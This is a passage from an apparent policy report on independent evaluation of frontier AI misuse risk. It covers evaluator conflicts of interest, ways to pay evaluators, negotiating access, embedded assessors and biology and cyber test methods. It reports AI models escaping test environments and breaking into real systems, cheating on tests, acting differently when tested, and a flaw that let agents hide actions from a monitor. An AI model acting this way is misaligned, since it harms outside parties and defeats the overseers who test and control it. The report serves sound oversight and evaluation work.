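- A former OpenAI consultant, whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

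Bak-Coleman also thinks the rules on competitors are too weak. AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control an evaluator that assesses the other without breaking that rule. The evaluator would only have to disclose any stake the rival held. The rules for American panels that write heart treatment guidelines are stricter. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake.

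Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1's questions about shares extend only to a spouse or dependant, so an evaluator could give his shares to his sister or a friend and have nothing specific to declare. An evaluator might also soften a report because he wants the company to invite him back, which Bak-Coleman argues AEF-1 cannot deal with. The evaluator's donors may also own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has all of these conflicts and takes a job at the company after giving it a favourable report, yet no specific question on the checklist would require him to disclose any of them.

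The only reply Bak-Coleman records came after his first essay, when people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1 itself. He then wrote this second essay about what he found there. But the standard and its users do have partial answers. AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator would read as covering a job offer. METR seems to have read it that way, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. However, a general duty lets the person with the conflict decide what is relevant. Transluce's policy also goes beyond the gaps he found by promising to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees, though it sets no look-back period.

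The Forum could fix the gap on past jobs with one sentence, and the gaps on siblings and rivals with a few more. The conflict over future access is harder to fix. Every evaluator who wants to test another unreleased model has it, so disclosing it does almost nothing to help readers identify which evaluators were influenced by it. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which evaluators get access to remove the conflict.

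### What happened when other industries changed who pays

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. By law, the factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system that made four changes:

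- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a price they had negotiated with the plant.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of the sites and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

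Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what answer their clients needed. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

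Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This is perhaps the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Pointing to the integrity of an evaluator's staff therefore doesn't answer the objection about who pays them.

The trial doesn't show which of the changes caused the effect, because the treated plants got the first three together. If the repeat measurements were what kept auditors honest, a pooled fund alone would achieve much less. Repeat measurements are also hard to copy in AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but a second red team may break a filter that the first could not, because it had a better idea. Other parts of the work are easier to repeat. Another evaluator could rerun a sample of automated biology tests, or send marked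 requests through each access route to see whether the filter catches them.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors and a regulator. With only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and fewer who can assess help with a pathogen, a random draw might have only three or four candidates, but it would still stop the developer from choosing the most accommodating one. The lack of a regulator is harder to make up for, because factories had to submit to an audit and could face penalties for what it found, whereas an AI developer that dislikes the evaluator it draws can usually decline the evaluation. The trial is therefore better evidence that independent payment would make reports more honest than it is evidence that such payment would make AI companies safer.

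Credit rating is the best-known case of an industry that kept its conflict of interest. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the issuer, who wants a high grade, has usually paid the fee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could also take their business to whichever agency offered the best grade. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States had that grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

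The agencies also relied on poor models of house prices, so payment wasn't the only cause. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) separates payment from other causes. For a few years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors and gave the same bonds lower grades. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose to Moody's level.

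Much of this carries over to AI, where a few large customers choose among a few assessors of a complex product that outsiders can't easily judge. The conflict is milder in AI for now because few customers or laws yet depend on a clean evaluation. Bond issuers badly needed a triple-A grade because regulators let banks and funds treat securities that had one as very safe. The pressure on AI evaluators will probably grow as laws and contracts start to require their approval. But lenient evaluations are harder to detect in AI. Bonds default in public, so everyone eventually learned that the grades were wrong, whereas a lenient assessment of biological misuse might go unnoticed for decades simply because nobody attempted an attack.

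In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors to plants. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and the regulator did not adopt it.

### Who can punish an unwelcome finding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. This is close to the Gujarat design, but without the repeat measurements. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million for each leading company, roughly what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and no assessor could stay with one company beyond a set period.

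The table compares the pooled fund with other ways to pay an evaluator, in the case where the evaluator has found something the developer would rather not publish.

| Who pays | Who can punish the evaluator | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The developer | It declines to renew the contract, and may cut off other business |
| Philanthropists | Donors; the developer | Donors stop giving; the developer withholds its next model |
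| A pooled fund | Companies acting together; a developer that can opt out | Companies lean on the fund's managers or stop contributing; one developer refuses access |
| An insurer | The insurer; the developer | The insurer hires a cheaper evaluator; the developer moves to a more lenient insurer |
| The state | Ministers and legislators | They cut the budget, change the mandate or replace the leadership |

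Philanthropy already supports some of the field. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative. CNBC reported that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. With this funding, METR can probably keep operating even if it loses any one AI company's goodwill. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donors can change their minds. Donations also don't give METR any right to see the next model, so developers still control its access even when they don't control its funding.

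Similarly, a pooled fund stops a company from choosing a friendly assessor only if the company can't leave the fund when it dislikes the assessor it is given. The companies would also need to stay out of the fund's appointments. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, provide the initial money, which makes the choice of managers especially important.

Insurers have a better motive than anyone else on the list, because they lose money if an evaluator misses a serious risk. Koivula and Tlaie point out that Germany's TÜV inspection bodies grew out of an association that local businessmen founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. But an insurer cares only about harm it would have to pay for. If the law doesn't hold a developer liable when a fraudster uses its model, the insurer has no reason to care how well the model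 resists fraud. The market also has trouble getting started because, according to an article in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. They would need good evaluators before they could price the policies that would fund the evaluation work.

With state funding, an evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money, and a state can also make access compulsory. UK AISI, for example, doesn't need AI companies' fees, although it has mostly relied on the companies to give it access voluntarily. But a government may have its own reasons to want an uncritical report, such as pride in a national champion or plans to use the model itself. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would instead license private verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without such oversight, these organisations could depend on the big developers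 for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would help only if a supervisor checked the evaluators' work and could revoke their licences.

A developer that wants a credible evaluation can act without waiting for any of these schemes. It can have an outside body choose the evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones, and pay that body the whole fee in advance. It can also promise the evaluator access to its next few models whatever the first report contains, and pay someone else to repeat part of the work.

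## Agreeing access, time and legal protection

Even an evaluator who is protected from punishment will learn little if the developer gives her the wrong version of the model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's new model would help with screening evasion, which in biology usually means getting an order for dangerous DNA past a supplier's checks. Every version with the safeguards used for customers refused. SecureBio also tested an early version without the biological classifiers, which are separate programs that scan for dangerous requests and answers and block them. That version rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had done better under the same conditions. The refusals on this task therefore depended almost entirely on the classifiers, and nobody with an ordinary account could have found that out. After SecureBio reported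 the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

### What each kind of access can settle

Access is easiest to negotiate one claim at a time. The evaluator writes down each claim the developer makes about misuse, then works out what kind of access they would need to find out if it is false.

| Access | A claim it lets an evaluator check | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
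| Public interface | "Our product refuses to help with nerve agents" | Which safeguard produced the refusal; what the model could do without safeguards |
| Interface with filters off | "The model itself refuses, even if the filter fails" | Whether the filter works; what the model knows but won't say |
| Helpful-only model | "The model gives novices no meaningful uplift" | Whether any safeguard works |
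| Model internals, such as the weights | "Nobody could cheaply train the refusals away" | Whether thieves could get the weights; what customers do with the product |
| Safeguard design | "The filter withstands attackers who know how it works" | Whether staff respond when the filter raises an alert |
| Usage logs | "We ban abusive accounts within a day" | Misuse that neither the company nor the evaluator recognises in the logs |
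| Staff and documents | "Managers followed our safety framework when they approved the release" | Whether the test results that the managers relied on were right |

When a model that refuses requests scores low, the evaluator can't easily tell whether it refused or lacked the capability. The helpful-only version largely removes this ambiguity, so it is the natural choice for measuring uplift. But its results are a poor guide to how the product behaves, since ordinary customers never get that version.

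Most conclusions depend on more than one row of the table. To judge the residual risk of biological misuse, an evaluator needs the helpful-only model to find out what an attacker would gain, and the released version to find out how hard it would be for the attacker to get it. If the developer offers only the released version, the evaluator can report on the safeguards but should not draw a conclusion about the overall risk.

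Giving an evaluator access to usage logs also intrudes on the privacy of customers who have done nothing wrong, because the logs contain their conversations. The developer can reduce the intrusion by letting the evaluator draw a random sample and removing names from it before she reads it.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Developers have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper with Google's support after consulting 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff. The paper covers only closed models, whose weights the public can't download.

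The matrix has a row for each kind of access, from sending queries to working with the servers, and a column for each thing that could go wrong. The columns cover stealing the model, learning enough to rebuild it, tampering with it, leaking information by accident, using an account after the work has ended, stolen passwords, weaponisation, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A cell is rated "high" if the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" if the access helps appreciably, and "low" if it helps only indirectly.

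Permission to read the model's internals, including its weights, rates as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them is the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds, but they still rate as a medium risk for theft because a rival who sends enough of them can train a copy on the answers. Evaluation results rate as a high risk for accidental exposure because they can reveal weaknesses testers have found.

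The matrix rates only the dangers of access. Hurel and colleagues discuss the value of access in a separate chapter, using three levels from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, which are different from the AI Assurance Levels. At AL1, the evaluator can only send queries and read basic documents. AL2 adds partial access to the model's workings and fuller documentation, and may let the evaluator train the model further. AL3 gives access to everything, including weights and training data, and Hurel and colleagues think it probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk. But they never combine value and danger in one score, so a developer who consults only the matrix will find only reasons to refuse, whatever the request. It would be better to start from the claim being tested and choose the least dangerous access that could still prove it false.

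Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, and few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023 and which then appeared in full on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Some ratings are also higher than the risk an evaluator adds. Query access is rated as a high risk for jailbreaks, but once a model is on sale, every customer can send the same queries, so one more tester adds almost no risk.

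The paper also proposes remedies. To prevent theft, the evaluator can examine the weights inside a sealed computing environment that doesn't let her export anything, while the developer logs her sessions. The contract can require her to destroy the data afterwards. Hardware security keys and automatically expiring passwords address stolen and forgotten accounts. If she discovers a dangerous capability, she has to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. The contract can also protect good-faith research from legal liability.

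Most of these measures barely hinder an honest evaluator. Session logs are more troublesome, because a developer that reads them can see an attack being developed and block it before the test is over. The evaluator should ask that only a security team read the logs and that nobody adjust the safeguards in response until she has finished.

An evaluation can be useful even under strict security. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise in July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to study the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They still found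 several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

RUSI's paper focuses on what people might do with access and mostly sets aside models that misbehave. That gap became clear soon afterwards, in July 2026, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models.

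It has since resumed them under the conditions listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators should keep the test environment off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision, and run a monitor that stops the test if the model goes beyond its permitted targets. These conditions are sensible but take time to meet, so the contract shouldn't count the preparation as testing time.

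### How many days

SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings that Friday. On 6 November it received updated versions that were candidates for launch. It delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. The early report was useful because it gave OpenAI time to make changes. OpenAI had only one full working day to respond to anything new in the final report, unless it was willing to postpone the launch. SecureBio's access to an earlier model, GPT-5.5, was also short, lasting from 2 to 9 April.

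An evaluator with a week of access can run many automated tests but will struggle to do much else. Finding out whether novices work better with the model requires recruiting people and observing them, which may take weeks or months in a biology laboratory. A short deadline also makes attacks on safeguards less effective, because a red team learns by failing and trying something different. The 400 hours in the sample audit criterion for resistance would occupy ten people for a working week.

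Rushed evaluators may also skip the checks needed to trust automated results, such as comparing the grader with human judges or finding out whether a low score came from the model or from a badly written prompt. Most of these omissions make the model look safer than it is, because evaluators find fewer abilities and fewer weaknesses in the safeguards when they search for less time.

Lack of time can also force evaluators to delegate their judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mother Jones reported that the three outside researchers who investigated had only two days on site at first, and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they passed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly worse than people's.

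An evaluator who can't get more time can at least disclose the shortage. SecureBio commits to stating in its public reports which versions it tested, how long it had them, and, if the time was too short, how that probably weakened its assessment of the risk. Readers should check for such a statement before looking at the scores.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could solve both problems because they would see more and stay longer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

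Six days after the pledge, Anthropic chose Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have employee-like access, which will let them watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord. It chose four assessors:

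- **Apollo Research** will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR and OpenAI haven't yet agreed the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring.
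- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Contact with employees is more restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report from NPR, says that, for example, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four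 assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in his newsletter thezvi, was glad the work was happening at all but thought the access was nothing like an employee's. He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

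Limiting auditors to an approved list of contacts would seriously hamper a misuse audit. If someone switched off the biological filter on one product for a week, the person who remembers may well be an engineer nobody thought to include.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what the company called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

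The public record doesn't show who is right. AI companies have secrets to protect, and CNA notes that they worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who has read about them may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions without written permission.

None of OpenAI's four engagements appears to cover misuse. OpenAI says the first assessments concern alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. Those safeguards are meant to catch OpenAI's own models misbehaving, whereas a misuse audit would test whether a customer can get help with a weapon. Accenture's work at Anthropic comes closer because it includes red-teaming and tests of the model's safeguards. It could easily cover misuse, but Anthropic said in September that many details were still undecided.

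Misuse evaluators currently work mostly under ordinary short contracts. SecureBio had less than three weeks to study biological misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra, while Apollo has four months inside OpenAI to study whether models might subvert their developers. If a developer calls longer access impractical, an evaluator can fairly cite Apollo's access.

### Testing without a contract

Outsiders can test a public product without the developer's invitation, but terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, which testing those safeguards requires. The company's automated checks may also flag a researcher who asks about nerve agents as malicious and close her account, which ends the study.

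Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these rules deter good-faith research and proposed two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. A university or other independent body could vet applicants to keep criminals from posing as researchers, and people who lost their accounts could appeal. Several companies already protected researchers who looked for conventional security flaws, but some reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers with embarrassing results couldn't put much trust in the protection.

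Evaluators who test whether a model will produce sexual images of children need permission from the state as well as from the developer, because a company can't waive criminal law. In many countries, creating such images is a crime even when it is done for testing. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals that draw on software security, where researchers have long reported flaws privately so that companies can fix them before criminals learn of them. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, along with rules of conduct for researchers. It asks developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and include legal protection. It also calls for a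 shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

Developers have adopted parts of this, mostly as bounties for particular flaws. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's biological safeguards across a whole set of questions. Such programmes allow testers to attack the model and offer to pay them for reporting flaws. However, the companies chose the participants and the targets, and OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement, so its programme gave the public little independent evidence. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that any developer can adopt. An outsider should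 check whether the developer has adopted it, and whether it covers jailbreaking and protects researchers from account bans as well as lawsuits.

### Terms to settle before signing

- **Versions.** The contract names the claims under test and the versions of the model that the evaluator will get, with the safeguards active in each. The developer reports any change during the test.
- **Time.** The contract counts working days from the moment access works. If the developer is late, the deadline moves.
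- **Retest.** The evaluator gets time with the version that the developer intends to release, early enough for the company to act on what she finds.
- **People and records.** She can choose whom to interview and which records to sample, and employees have written assurance that they may answer her.
- **Secrecy of the test.** The contract says who may read her prompts and session logs, and bars the developer from using them to change the safeguards before she finishes.
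- **Security.** Both sides agree on devices, storage, deletion, the date when accounts close, and who is responsible if a model or its secrets escape.
- **Legal protection.** The developer waives the terms of service that the test would break, and promises not to sue or to ban accounts over good-faith work. Someone other than the developer decides disputes about good faith.
- **Dangerous findings.** The contract names the person she must tell and how quickly, and says whom else she may warn if the developer doesn't act.
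- **Shortfalls.** She may tell readers what access she asked for and didn't get.

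## Testing what the model adds to an attacker and whether safeguards hold

Once access is settled, the evaluator has to find out how much the model would help an attacker who got past its safeguards, and how hard it is to get past them. SecureBio tested both for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a small group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026 and to the public in July. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is still a good example, even though OpenAI has since released stronger models, because SecureBio used most of the methods that evaluators have, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the developer's account of the same tests.

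### From threat model to test

In OpenAI's threat model for biology, an AI model could contribute to harm in two main ways. It could help a novice make and use a known biological or chemical threat, or help an expert create or modify a known biological one. OpenAI worked with outside experts to break one example, a respiratory virus, into the stages an attacker would have to complete. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single harmful answer. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries most about attacks on industrial control systems, widely used software and international banking. It thinks the groups who might attempt these attacks currently lack the necessary skill, time, hardware or money.

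Evaluators can't test a real attack, so every test of the steps where attackers get stuck is a substitute. SecureBio's main virology test covers laboratory methods that someone could misuse but leaves out overtly hazardous material. One set of tasks for AI agents covers part of an attacker's route, including designing genetic sequences, getting an order past a DNA supplier's checks and assembling the pieces. Neither test shows whether a person could buy the equipment, keep cells alive by hand or avoid attracting the police.

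SecureBio tested several pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, all with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. It mainly reports on the version that OpenAI described as representative of the launch, which still had its trained refusals, and on a helpful-only version of the same model. It tested the safeguards after the limited release.

### Knowledge tests

SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol four written tests. Three cover practical work in virology, in molecular biology, and with especially dangerous human pathogens. The fourth, World-Class Bio, has 96 open-ended questions about things only a handful of specialists know, and a grader checks each answer against a list of points it must and must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5, and beat every human expert on all four tests.

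A percentage on such a test means little without the human scores. The virology test gives credit for a question only if the answer picks out every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's best result of 53.5% is more than twice the experts' average. The human scores have weaknesses, though. SecureBio noted in its report on GPT-5.5 that experts often answered only part of a test, and that one answered just two questions on World-Class Bio. People still do better than models on some tests. When OpenAI asked models to find and fix mistakes in published laboratory protocols, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, while a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 with PhDs scored 54%.

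World-Class Bio has only 96 questions, so a gain of nine points amounts to about nine more right answers. If those questions are a random sample of the ones SecureBio could have asked, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 68% extends about nine points either way. SecureBio's published margins are far narrower, at 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, probably because they come from running the same questions many times. Repeated runs show how stable the score is on those questions, but the model could still do better or worse on different ones. Comparing two models is more reliable, since both answer the same questions. Even so, SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% in April and 59.7% in the later comparison, a difference of more than six points that presumably came from a change in the version or the settings.

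Leaked questions can inflate a model's score, so SecureBio forbids developers from training models on its tests. It also adds canary strings to the tests, unusual runs of characters that make leaked copies easy to find.

Refusals lower a model's score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards. Excluding the refused questions doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test when refusals were excluded, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been easier. Testing a helpful-only version of the model avoids most of this problem.

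If a helpful-only model does badly on these tests after a serious effort to get the best from it, that is fairly good evidence that it can't help much with the steps the tests cover. A high score is harder to interpret. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio and its AI work, say in *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk is an open question.

### Agentic tasks

In an agentic test, the model gets software tools and a job with many steps. SecureBio's ReproBAIT gives it a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and asks it to rebuild the tool. The tools that GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt reached, on average, 82% of the originals' published performance. This score measures how well the rebuilt tools performed, not the share that worked or the share of steps to a weapon that the model completed. The helpful-only version reached 85%, and GPT-5.5 had already reached 82%,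 so neither the refusal training nor the newer model made much difference on this task.

Refusal training made a large difference on screening evasion: the launch version refused the task outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record. The helpful-only version reliably found a way past one commercial screening program, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient to carry out. On a third task, in protein design, the launch version did better than any other model on every part it attempted but refused the highest-level planning.

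Deciding what counts as a refusal takes some care. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then did part of it anyway. On one planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks, because the "safer" alternative it offered met many of the criteria for the original request. A grader that looks only for phrases like "I can't help" would have marked all of those answers safe.

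### A simulated attack on a company

Cyber evaluators can get much closer to the real crime, because they can build a computer network and let the model attack it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, describes the hardest network AISI has built so far. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

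The model succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on another one.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, which should have taken some work. AISI tested the models' capability but did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

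Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies.

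Other weaknesses in cyber tests make a model look less capable than it is. AISI acknowledges that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve on its results. Testers may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would, a problem called weak elicitation. It is hard to rule out because nobody knows in advance how much more the model can do. Results also depend on which version is tested. Earlier in 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

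Results from a few runs can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one of AISI's easier simulations in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time.

Models also cheat on tests, which can greatly change their scores. AISI recorded attempts to cheat in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples in its cyber tests. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 exercises in a public set by looking up answers online. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 11 hours, and the estimate rose to over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

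When a model cheats during a misuse test, someone has to read the transcript before the evaluator decides whether to discard the run. Breaking into a part of the system that the model was supposed to leave alone may show the ability that worries people, since an attacker doesn't care about the rules, but copying an answer from a website doesn't.

Disconnecting a test from the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, stops models from looking up answers and protects people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test with open internet access in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what they could do.

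A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, such as by refusing more than usual or hiding what it can do. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but mention them less. When Apollo gave the model a reason to answer questions wrongly, its accuracy didn't drop, which is some evidence that it wasn't hiding its ability, at least in that set-up.

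Evaluators can't determine marginal risk from these scores unless they have run the same tests on whatever else an attacker could use. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the cyber abilities of this Chinese model, which anyone can download, as about equal to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in June. If a gap of about four months is typical, a new closed model may pose a lot of marginal risk when it is released and very little within a year.

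### Expert probing

Written tests can't catch a problem that nobody thought to write a question about, so SecureBio also has specialists talk to the model freely. For GPT-5.5, three PhD biologists spent about 22 hours on this. One of them gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study not yet published, so it could hardly have memorised them. It also misread a scientific paper and didn't correct the mistake until the expert pointed it out.

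SecureBio's specialists used the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. They judged that it gave experts meaningful uplift on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective. According to OpenAI's summary, laboratory scientists with little computing experience are one group who could gain a lot.

This is valuable information, but "uplift" here is the experts' impression, since nobody gave the same problems to similar experts without the model. The experts could also see when an answer was wrong, which a novice often can't, so the model may be more useful to them than to the amateur in the threat model. 22 hours is also far less than the months a serious attacker might spend.

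### Trials with people

To measure uplift directly, an evaluator has to give the model to some people but not others and compare how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers were off.

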